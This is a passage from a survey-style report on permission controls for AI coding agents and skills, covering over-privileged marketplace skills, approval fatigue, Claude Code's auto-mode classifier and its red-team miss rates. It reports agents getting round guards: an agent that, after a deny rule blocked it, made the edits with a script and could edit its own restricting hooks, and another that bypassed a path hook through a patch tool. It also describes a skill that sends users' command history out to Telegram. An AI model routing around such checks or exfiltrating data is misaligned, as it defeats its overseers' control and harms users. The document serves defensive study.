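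Such alternatives are common in some services. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* used the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish. It found more than one smallest sufficient grant for 3.2% of Google tasks and for 29.8–33.3% of tasks in Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft's online services. The alternative grants always allowed different operations. Ranking them by risk often doesn't settle the choice, because they tend to get the same rank. Microsoft's scale puts a grant that reaches 355 endpoints (addresses that each offer an operation) on the same level as one that reaches 11.

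This also makes permission lists harder to score. If a benchmark accepts only one correct answer, a policy that uses an equally small alternative scores lower on both precision and recall. In such cases, it is fairer to check whether the task succeeds and attacks fail, as AuthBench also does, than to compare lists.

### Training agents to leave access unused

An overly broad list does less harm if the agent uses only what it needs. However, *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found that agents frequently choose tools with more privileges than necessary, and that additional training can reduce this without making the agents less capable.

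Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a small model to hold back. They score each action from 0 to 1 on six kinds of risk: changing data, running code, reaching outside the environment, reading secrets, having wide effects and leaving lasting changes. Every task has a reviewed limit for each kind, and only the amount above the limit counts against the agent:

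excess = max(highest risk in the run − limit for the task, 0)

If a user only wants a suggestion for fixing a bug, reading the bug report is within the limits, but editing the code exceeds them. The edit would be fine if the user had asked for the fix. A blocked attempt still counts as exceeding the limits, because the agent tried to use access it had no reason to use.

After training on 1,500 tasks, the model completed 98.48% of its test runs safely, up from 64.36%. The share of runs in which it completed the task but used excess access fell from 4.56% to 0.79%, which accounts for about a ninth of the rise in safe runs. Most of the rest came from the model learning to do the tasks correctly. Tu and Tu trained the model three times and chose the best version for the full test. On a smaller set of tasks, that version scored 97.63% and the other two about 86%, so repeating the training might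 produce a lower score.

Tu and Tu present this as an addition to permission checks and sandboxes, not a replacement. Training the model doesn't restrain a skill's scripts.

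## Measurements of published skills and of the systems that run them

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined tens of thousands of skills from public marketplaces for actions that exceed what a user asked for. Benchmarks can't show how often published skills do this. Their tool, SkillScope, checks each action against a particular request. The paper, also called *SkillScope*, was accepted at the computer security conference ACM CCS.

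### How SkillScope judges an action

SkillScope counts an action as over-privileged if the user's request doesn't authorise it or if the task succeeds without it. It covers only actions that matter for security, such as reading sensitive data, sending data elsewhere, running commands and making lasting changes.

Wu and colleagues illustrate this with "repo-assistant", a skill that analyses code repositories. It can summarise recent commits, collect details about the user's machine and send the report to an outside address. All of this is legitimate if the user asks for an analysis that covers the machine's setup and wants the report shared. If the user only wants a local summary of risky commits, the task doesn't require reading files with secret keys or sending anything out.

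SkillScope works in three stages:

1. It turns the skill's instructions and scripts into a graph of actions. Links in the graph show the order of the actions, the data that passes between them and the conditions that control them. A language model compares each action with the skill's stated purpose and keeps the suspicious ones as candidates. Sending the report is a candidate because it is appropriate for some requests only.
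2. It writes user requests that should lead to each candidate, and creates a toy repository for the skill to work on. It then runs the skill twice for each request in an isolated environment, once unchanged and once with the candidate removed. A language model judges whether the request authorised the action and whether the second run still achieved the user's goal. If the local summary is just as good when nothing is sent, sending the report was unnecessary.
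3. It rewrites the skill so that the action has a condition attached. The new version of "repo-assistant" would send the report only if the user asks for that. If a script mixes the two jobs, SkillScope splits it into separate parts.

The second stage resembles Aletheia's test of permissions, which a hostile author could defeat with a script that fails unless it can read the user's keys. SkillScope's authorisation check helps against such a script because a request for a summary of commits doesn't authorise reading the keys, even though doing so might look necessary. But the check depends on a model interpreting the request correctly.

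### What SkillScope found

Wu and colleagues collected 110,046 skills from two marketplaces, ClawHub and SkillsMP. After they removed duplicates and skills that were no longer available, 68,312 valid skills remained. SkillScope found possible over-privilege in 8,328 of them and confirmed it in 6,590, about 9.6% of the valid skills.

One of these skills, "deep-work", tracks periods of focused work and charts them. When a user asks for a report on the last seven days, its instructions also have the agent send the report, network settings and the user's command history to someone on Telegram.

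In 5,092 of the 6,590 skills, the over-privileged actions came only from the written instructions, so a scanner that reads only scripts would miss more than three quarters of these skills.

A careless author can also include an unnecessary step, so the 9.6% is not an estimate of how many skills are malicious. Over-privileged actions occurred in 7,033 of the 16,743 test requests, but SkillScope wrote those requests to reach suspicious actions, so neither figure shows how often over-privilege occurs in everyday use.

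### How many of the flagged skills are false alarms

To measure accuracy, Wu and colleagues labelled 200 skills by hand, half of them over-privileged and half not. SkillScope flagged 95 of the 100 over-privileged skills and 6 of the 100 others. Its precision, here the share of flagged skills that really were over-privileged, was therefore 95/101, or 94.06%, and its recall was 95%. The F1 score combines the two:

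F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 94.53%

The best of six existing scanners scored 86.87%, although most such tools look for malicious skills rather than over-privilege. SkillScope's score fell to 79.22% when the researchers replaced the paired runs with a model that only read the skill.

Precision depends on how common over-privilege is in the sample. If 6% of acceptable skills trigger a false alarm, SkillScope would flag about 4,100 of the 68,312 skills even if none of them were over-privileged. Let p be the true share of over-privileged skills. If the test set's error rates applied to the whole corpus, then

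0.95p + 0.06(1 − p) = 0.0965

which gives a p of about 4.1%. Only about 2,660 of the 6,590 flagged skills would then be over-privileged, and precision would be about 40% rather than 94%.

A manual check of 300 flagged skills contradicts this estimate. Reviewers confirmed 282 of them, a weighted precision of 94.2% (95% confidence interval 91.5% to 96.9%). Both results can be right only if the false alarm rate in the corpus is about 0.6%, a tenth of the rate in the test set.

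That is plausible because the skills in the test set were more complex. SkillScope's graphs contained just over one action per skill in the corpus but more than ten per skill in the 200-skill test set, and each extra action is another chance for a false alarm. SkillScope wrongly flagged 21 of the test set's 1,824 acceptable actions, or 1.2%. At that rate, it would raise about 890 false alarms across the 77,190 actions in the corpus, so most of the 6,590 cases would still be genuine.

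The manual check is probably more accurate than the 40% estimate, but it may somewhat favor SkillScope. The reviewers saw SkillScope's evidence and explanation for each case, which could have swayed them. They checked only flagged skills, so the number of over-privileged skills that SkillScope missed is unknown.

### Adding conditions to the actions

Wu and colleagues then tested the third stage on the 95 over-privileged skills that SkillScope had correctly identified. The rewriting reduced the number of cases in which a particular request triggered an over-privileged action from 472 to 54, a fall of 88.56%. The rewritten skills also worked in commercial agents, where over-privileged actions fell by 86% in Cursor, 90% in Trae, and somewhere in between in Claude Code and Codex.

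The agent still completed all 249 legitimate tasks with the rewritten skills. When the researchers deleted the over-privileged actions instead, it completed only 144. This supports judging actions by request, since many of the deleted actions were needed for some other task.

The tests appear to have used the requests from which SkillScope derived its conditions, so results could be worse for new requests. A more basic limitation is that the model decides whether most of the conditions apply, because they are sentences in SKILL.md. Wu and colleagues report that agents sometimes missed a condition surrounded by a lot of other text. A prompt injection might also make the model treat the action as requested by the user. The rewriting therefore reduces an agent's mistakes in following the skill, but it doesn't enforce a limit.

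### How often skills declare allowed-tools

SkillScope examines what skills do, whatever their headers say. Other researchers have counted how many skills pre-approve tools through the allowed-tools field.

Gao, Baltes and colleagues (2026), in *From Registry to Repository*, studied skills for software engineering from two places: the skills.sh registry, where they took skills with at least 20 installs, and ordinary projects on GitHub with at least 10 stars. Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, sampled moderately popular skills from ClawHub and SkillsMP. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) describes a single curated library for researchers. The shares differ considerably:

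| Where the skills came from | Skills examined | Share that declare allowed-tools |
| :- | :- | :- |
| skills.sh | 13,206 | 15.0% |
| GitHub projects | 16,244 | 12.5% |
| ClawHub | 2,196 | 17.7% |
| SkillsMP | 3,865 | 9.9% |
| The scientific library | 163 | 61.3% |

The four large samples all fall between 10% and 18%, although the researchers chose them in different ways. Most skills seem to declare nothing and leave the host's usual permissions in place. The scientific library is an outlier, probably because one team wrote 131 of its 163 skills and would tend to use the same header fields throughout.

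Even if only a small share of skills declare the field, the number can be large. *GitSkills* (Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues, 2026) found 3.8 million SKILL.md files in public GitHub repositories in July 2026, containing 1.88 million distinct texts. *SkillsBench* (2026) counted about 2.0 million skills, mostly on marketplaces. If one in eight of the distinct GitHub files declared the field, the total would be more than 200,000. This estimate is rough because the samples above left out many unpopular skills.

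Half of the files on GitHub are exact copies of another file, so one author's tool list can end up in many repositories. Gao and colleagues found that developers never changed 1,295 of 2,462 reused skills after copying them, although the original author had since updated 40.2% of those. If an author narrows an overly broad grant, people with older copies may never receive the change.

### How broad the lists are

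Of the 100 skills in the scientific library that declare tools, 94 list a shell, 92 list file writing and 78 list file editing. In a host that honours the field, these lists pre-approve most of what a coding agent can do. The library's skills are for research, which often involves running code, so their lists may be broader than average.

Pandey and colleagues compared the lists of pre-approved tools with what each skill could do. A language model, usually Claude Haiku 4.5, read every file in the skill and recorded its capabilities, such as running shell commands or connecting to the network. Among the 770 skills with a list, 22% of the lists matched these capabilities, 39% left something out, 19% included something the skill didn't seem to need, and 20% did both.

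Pandey and colleagues say that 59% of the lists leave something out and so understate what the skill can do. This is a problem for anyone who reads the field as a full inventory. But an author who leaves the shell off the list is following least privilege, because the user is still asked to approve shell commands.

The lists that include too much, 39% of the total, matter more for permissions because they remove prompts needlessly. They belong to 304 skills, about 5% of those with a readable header. But the practical effect is often small, because the most common unneeded permission was to read files, which Claude Code already allows without asking inside the working directories.

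This comparison uses broad classes of capability, so it doesn't distinguish a skill that pre-approves one git command from a skill that pre-approves the whole shell. Pandey and colleagues don't report how many lists restrict the shell to particular commands, which would be the most useful figure for judging how much access skill authors grant.

Metano Labs, where three of the study's five authors work, built the scanner, and nobody outside the company has evaluated it. The company hasn't released the scanned skills or the full results.

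### Why the published rates differ so much

Reported rates of unsafe or faulty skills range from a fraction of one percent to more than 90%, mostly because researchers counted different things.

*What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported the highest rate, with at least one "defect" in 91.8% of 138,133 skills. Most of the defects were packaging faults. For example, 44.3% of the skills had a heading that repeated the skill's name, which wastes a few tokens but is otherwise harmless. According to Pandey and colleagues, *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) found patterns associated with vulnerabilities in roughly a quarter of 31,132 skills.

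| What counts | Study | Skills | Share |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Any defect, including poor packaging | Zhang and colleagues | 138,133 | 91.8% |
| At least one powerful capability, such as running shell commands | Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 | 70.2% |
| Moderate or greater potential for harm, or a specific risk in the files | Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 | 49.0% |
| A pattern associated with vulnerabilities | *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 31,132 | About 25% |
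| An action that at least one test request didn't authorise or need | Wu and colleagues | 68,312 | 9.6% |
| Suspected malicious intent | Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 | 5.4% |

Wu et al. and Pandey et al. used the same two marketplaces, so the gap between 9.6% and 70.2% is probably due mainly to their different definitions. For example, a skill that only runs a project's tests would count as powerful in one study because it needs the shell, but as acceptable in the other.

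Estimates of how many skills are malicious also depend on the standard of proof. The 5.4% comes from a model's scores, and about a third of the skills with any sign of a threat were openly published tools for security testing or attacks. Pandey and colleagues cite another study that started with 98,380 skills, ran the 4,287 most suspicious ones and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the total. The first method probably counts some harmless skills as malicious, and the second can miss malicious skills that didn't look suspicious enough to run.

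Pandey and colleagues found that half of the skills they studied run shell commands. skil-lock, which makes a scanning tool, reported 39% in *We scanned 17,000 Claude Code skills. 39% run shell commands*, and found that only 4% declare it. Its sample came from Claude Code folders on GitHub rather than from marketplaces.

A capability in a skill's files may also go unused. Pandey and colleagues had an agent run nearly all of the skills once in a sandbox and recorded shell use for only about one in twelve. A single run covers few of a skill's possible steps, so this share is a minimum.

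Of the skills that Pandey and colleagues placed in the two highest categories of potential harm, 1,306 showed no sign of malicious intent and 315 did. A marketplace that removed only malicious skills would therefore leave most of these in place, and users would still have to decide what to let them do.

### Permissions attached to a skill or to an agent

Xia and colleagues reviewed 36 agent systems and 51 papers, and they distinguish permissions attached to a skill from permissions attached to an agent.

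In the first arrangement, which Copilot CLI and Claude Code both use, the skill includes its own pre-approvals. GitHub's documentation describes a skill that converts images with a small script and can pre-approve the shell so the script runs without a prompt. Xia and colleagues point out that pre-approving the shell extends the user's trust well beyond that one script.

In the second arrangement, whoever sets up the agent decides which tools it may use, and every skill it loads works within those limits. Claude Code's subagents can also work this way, with preloaded skills and a separately configured list of tools.

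Attaching permissions to a skill is convenient because the skill can then be used in any project with the permissions it needs. It also lets a stranger propose those permissions. Attaching them to the agent leaves the decision to the user or organisation, but a skill may then fail because it needs a tool that the agent doesn't have. Someone has to keep the agent's permissions matched to the skill's needs as both change. For skills from unfamiliar authors, attaching permissions to the agent seems safer, since a failed step does less harm than an unwanted permission.

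Xia and colleagues also examined eight systems in more detail, mostly through their documentation. The systems vary in how a skill can affect the host's permission decisions:

| System | What a skill can contribute |
| :- | :- |
| Claude Code, Copilot CLI, Aeon | Declarations that the host considers when it decides on permissions |
| Hermes Agent | Names of environment variables to pass into the sandbox |
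| OpenClaw | Programs that the host can add to its list of permitted ones |
| Codex, Microsoft Agent Framework, Snowflake Cortex Agents | Nothing documented |

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Code applies the allowed-tools field, but the company's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, doesn't read it. Many of the declarations counted above therefore have no effect in some hosts.

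The eight systems were rated on nine functions. Six of these cover supplying skills, loading them and controlling what they do. The systems fully provided these six in 47 of 48 cases, though 11 of the 47 depended on particular settings or sources. The other three functions cover recording what happened, checking whether a skill was used properly and improving it afterwards. For these three, 14 of 24 ratings were partial or missing.

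Incomplete records make it hard to study pre-approval in real use. To find out whether a skill's grant let a harmful command run, an investigator needs to know which version of the skill was loaded, what the host decided and what the command did. Claude Code, Codex and Copilot CLI can link a skill to permission decisions and results, but the records that Xia and colleagues examined for Claude Code and Codex don't include the skill's version. If the skill has since changed, the records may not show which grant applied.

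The researchers chose the eight rated systems for their variety, so the ratings can't show how common each arrangement is. One researcher assigned all the ratings, and a system may have functions that its company hasn't documented.

### Testing the rules in Deep Agents

Xia and colleagues went beyond documentation and tested Deep Agents, an open-source host from LangChain. They wrote a skill with a small program that adds three numbers for a report but can also overwrite a file. The host had a deny rule against writing to that file's folder.

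The rule stopped the built-in file tool from changing the file, but not the skill's program, which ran through the shell. This matches LangChain's documentation, which states that such rules cover only the file tools. But someone who wrote the rule and tested it only with the file tool could easily have believed the file was safe.

The researchers then made every shell command require approval. They rejected the command that would change the file, which stayed intact, and the skill still produced the correct total when they approved the command for the report. This setting let them block the harmful command without disabling the skill, but it prompts the user for every shell command and relies on them to recognise the harmful one.

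They also tested whether the skill's allowed-tools field made a difference, using one version that listed the shell and another that listed only file reading. The host showed the model both lists but ignored them when enforcing permissions. Without the approval requirement, the program changed the file under either list. When approval was required, listing the shell didn't remove the prompt.

The researchers scripted the model's actions, so the test reliably shows what the host enforces, but not how often a real model would try to change the file. The test covered only one version and configuration of Deep Agents. An organisation can run the same kind of check on its own host by trying to change a harmless test file through each tool that can write files.

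## Surveys, usage data and incident reports

In the Deep Agents test, approval prompts protected the file because the researchers already knew which command to reject. A user at work has to recognise such a command among many harmless ones. Surveys, usage logs and incident reports give some idea of how often users do.

### What developers report about their own approvals

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They recruited participants in August and September 2026 through social media, referrals and Prolific, which pays people to take surveys. Half used an agent every day, 79% used Claude Code, and 64% lived in the United States. The researchers removed almost two-thirds of the 583 submissions they received, mostly because people had finished too quickly. This probably kept out many bots and careless answers,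 but it may also have removed some genuine respondents.

The survey asked how carefully people review the code an agent writes. It also asked how often they approve seven types of action without close review, including reading files with secrets, changing production settings and running destructive commands. Of the 105 developers who said they carefully review most or all generated code, 61% often approve at least one of these types without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference could easily be due to chance, so careful code review seems to be a poor guide to how carefully someone checks an agent's actions.

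"At least one of seven" is an easy threshold to reach, and the shares for single types were much lower. They still ranged from 21% of developers who often let an agent read secrets and other sensitive files without a close look to 36% for using the internet, external services or connected tools.

Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions.

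Developers who inspect diffs, which show a change line by line, looked more closely at four of the seven types, including destructive commands and reading secrets. Wu, Wermke and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. A prompt to run a skill's script doesn't give them anything similar.

The survey had no questions about allow rules, so we can't tell from it how much respondents had pre-approved. Approving a familiar command without much thought can also be reasonable, and the researchers treat it as a habit rather than a mistake.

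For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers consider an underestimate because the answers were self-reported. One interviewee said that reading every request defeats the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

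More than three-quarters of these developers said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 64% said they look harder at requests they didn't expect. This works only if the prompt makes the risk visible. Earlier research on phone permissions and browser warnings, reviewed by Salerno and colleagues, found that people often paid little attention to permission requests and noticed repeated warnings less and less.

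### What usage logs and a planted command add

Usage logs record what people did, so they avoid the bias of flattering self-reports. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Neither explains its counting method, so the difference may not be a real increase.

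A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97% of requests are harmless, someone who reads every one will approve 97%. Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, but that comparison is weak because rejecting a plan is the normal way to ask for changes.

In an Anthropic experiment with 1,053 paid testers, a research vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with prompt fatigue.

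The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than developers whose files are at risk. The result is therefore more reliable as evidence that attention falls as prompts accumulate than as an estimate of the share of dangerous commands developers catch in their own work.

Approval habits also change with experience. According to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, an Anthropic study found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions use full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share is over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Resilient Cyber sees this as a deliberate shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes from the same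 study that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

Stepping in works well when an agent has misunderstood the task, which was the most common reason for stepping in in the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues. It works less well for a deletion or a leak, which may be over before anyone can react.

### Standing approvals

Many developers use standing approvals to reduce the number of prompts. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for the shell. It also reports that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% allow interpreters such as Python, which is nearly as broad. Anthropic's wording doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with a rule, but broad rules are common in either case. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypassPermissions mode.

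Users don't always consider these approvals carefully. In a small study reported in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. Salerno and colleagues advise designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, since it may only show that the user is tired. If a host saves a hurried approval as a lasting rule, that approval applies to every later session.

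In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether people are better protected against overreach when they set rules in advance. The 113 participants had no professional software background. Each supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, such as sending email and making purchases. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested. Some participants decided whether to approve each action, while others had a model review the actions. The rest chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something.

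The people with rules blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the unrequested actions than those who approved each action, and about 15 points fewer than the model. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", so most decisions came back to them as prompts. People in this group approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but the total time people spent was not reliably lower once setup was included.

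The participants who were asked to approve or block every action blocked roughly 60% of the unrequested ones, far more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. They faced only 18 prompts, about everyday matters, and had just practised judging examples from each category. How well people review actions therefore seems to depend heavily on how many prompts they get and how easy the prompts are to understand.

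### How auto mode decides

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and Team subscribers, and version 2.1.283 extended this to interactive sessions on every plan.

The classifier, which reviews actions in place of the user, doesn't see every one of them. Anthropic describes a fixed order of checks, which has these results:

| Tool call | What happens in auto mode |
| :- | :- |
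| Matches a deny rule | Claude Code blocks it |
| Matches an ask rule for particular commands | The user decides |
| Matches a narrow allow rule, such as `Bash(npm test)` | Runs without review |
| Reads a file, or edits one in the working directory | Usually runs without review |
| Writes to a protected path, such as Claude Code's own configuration | The classifier decides, even if an allow rule matches |
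| Deletes a critical folder, such as the user's home folder | The classifier decides, even if an allow rule matches |
| Matches only a broad allow rule, such as `Bash(python*)` | The classifier decides |
| Anything else, including most shell commands and web requests | The classifier decides |

The first time the agent's file tools try to read something outside the working directories, Claude Code asks the user whether to keep allowing such reads.

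In auto mode, Claude Code also suspends broad allow rules for package managers' run commands. The suspended rules apply again when auto mode ends. Anthropic acknowledges that its list of such rules will always be incomplete.

The classifier reads the user's messages, the project's CLAUDE.md instructions and most of the agent's tool calls. It doesn't read the agent's explanations, so they can't lead it to a bad decision. It also doesn't read tool results, so hostile text on a web page can't influence it directly. A separate program scans those results for prompt injections and warns the agent about suspicious text.

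This makes scripts that come with a skill harder for the classifier to assess. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier can read the script in the earlier tool call. A script that came with a skill doesn't appear in any tool call, so the classifier would normally see only the command that starts it. The classifier's default rules cover some cases of this kind, such as running code copied from an outside repository.

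The classifier is meant to check whether the user authorised an action, not just whether the action would help with the task. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent tries to delete branches on the shared server. The classifier should block this because the user may have meant only the local copies.

If a user tells the agent not to push, the classifier also treats that as a reason to block pushes. But it finds the restriction by rereading the conversation at every check, so the restriction can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any restriction that must hold.

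If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user. In a non-interactive session, where there is normally no user to prompt, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent keeps working.

### How often auto mode is wrong

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reasons about the same material more carefully before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages on three sets of actions:

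| Actions tested | Number | Error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | Wrongly allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data out | 1,000 | Wrongly allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the wrong refusals but lets more dangerous actions through. One wrong refusal in 250 harmless calls does little harm, since the agent can usually try something else. The 17% of dangerous actions let through matters more, and it is also the least certain number in the table. It corresponds to about nine of 52 actions, and with a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

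In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request) doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history on the server. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip all permission checks, but arguably worse for people who carefully approve every action.

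These rates describe an early version that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The classifier now runs on Sonnet 5 by default, and Anthropic has since added many rules. In the 2026 experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands testers saw. These included 800 that a tester had approved, and auto mode would have allowed only six that testers stopped.

The classifier did worse in tests designed to defeat it. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. The 7% figure includes attacks that Apollo had shared with Anthropic, but the classifier also caught about half of the previously missed attacks in a set that Anthropic never saw.

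Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired to test prompt injections, made 720 attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. This is weak evidence that the classifier works, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks at all. In the same evaluation, automated review had a clearer benefit in Codex, where 19.03% of the attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded with full access and 5.83% succeeded with Codex's automatic reviewer.

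Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using a model to grade the harm. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so part of the gap may come from differences in the people or their work.

Almost all of this evidence comes from Anthropic or from companies working with it. It gives good reason to think that auto mode is safer than approving prompts by reflex, but it doesn't compare auto mode with a careful reviewer. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review actions that make important changes to production systems.

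### Incidents and the rules that failed

Incident reports can prove that a weakness exists and show how it caused trouble, but not how common it is. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt hadn't made clear what the command would do. Some reports fall into both groups.

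The 80 cases make up 28% of all the reports. Without knowing how many sessions ended well, nobody can tell from this count how much automatic approval raises the risk. The share may partly reflect how common automatic approval is, since a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks turned off. The two shares aren't strictly comparable, because the reports also cover other circumstances.

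Anthropic has documented a gap in how Claude Code's auto mode handled allow rules. Claude Code's Monitor tool runs commands through the shell. Before version 2.1.236, auto mode set aside broad allow rules for the shell but not for Monitor, so if a user had allowed all uses of Monitor, its commands ran without the classifier's review. Auto mode now sets those rules aside too. The mistake shows how hard it is to list every kind of permission that lets an agent run arbitrary code.

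Bell Main (2026), in *Claude Code deny rules*, describes a deny rule that blocked edits in the wrong repository. A training project had one repository for code and another for lessons, each with a folder called `content`. The rule was supposed to stop Claude Code from editing the `content` folder in the code repository. But its path was relative to the current directory, so when the session moved to the lessons repository, the rule blocked the folder where the agent was supposed to work and left the one in the code repository unprotected.

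The agent reported the refusal and then made the edits with a script, which the rule didn't cover. Bell Main, who had misread the cause, at first told it to carry on. A later review found the same mistake in the rule protecting the code repository's `.env` file. It also found that the agent could edit the settings and hooks meant to restrict it.

Changing one character would tie the rule to the project folder. Bell Main didn't apply the change immediately because the result still depends on the folder where a session starts. Bell Main plans to test it first in fresh sessions, from several folders, with both the editing tool and the shell. Stopping the script as well would require a sandbox.

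In October 2026, Markus Eisele described a similar gap in DZone's *AI Coding Agent Guardrails*. Eisele wanted an agent called Bob Shell to edit source code and tests but leave the application's configuration alone, and wrote a hook to check the path of every edit. The hook covered the tool that writes files, but the agent made its changes with a tool that applies patches, so the check never ran.

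Eisele had asked for the edits, and they did no harm. Eisele extended the hook to all four of the agent's editing tools, but it still didn't cover shell commands. The hook then blocked a legitimate edit because the edit's details weren't where the documentation said they would be, and Eisele had to fix that too.

Neither the finished code nor its passing test showed that the check had been skipped. Eisele found out by reading the record of tool calls. Few developers seem to do this. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, only 20% said they log or audit what their agents do.
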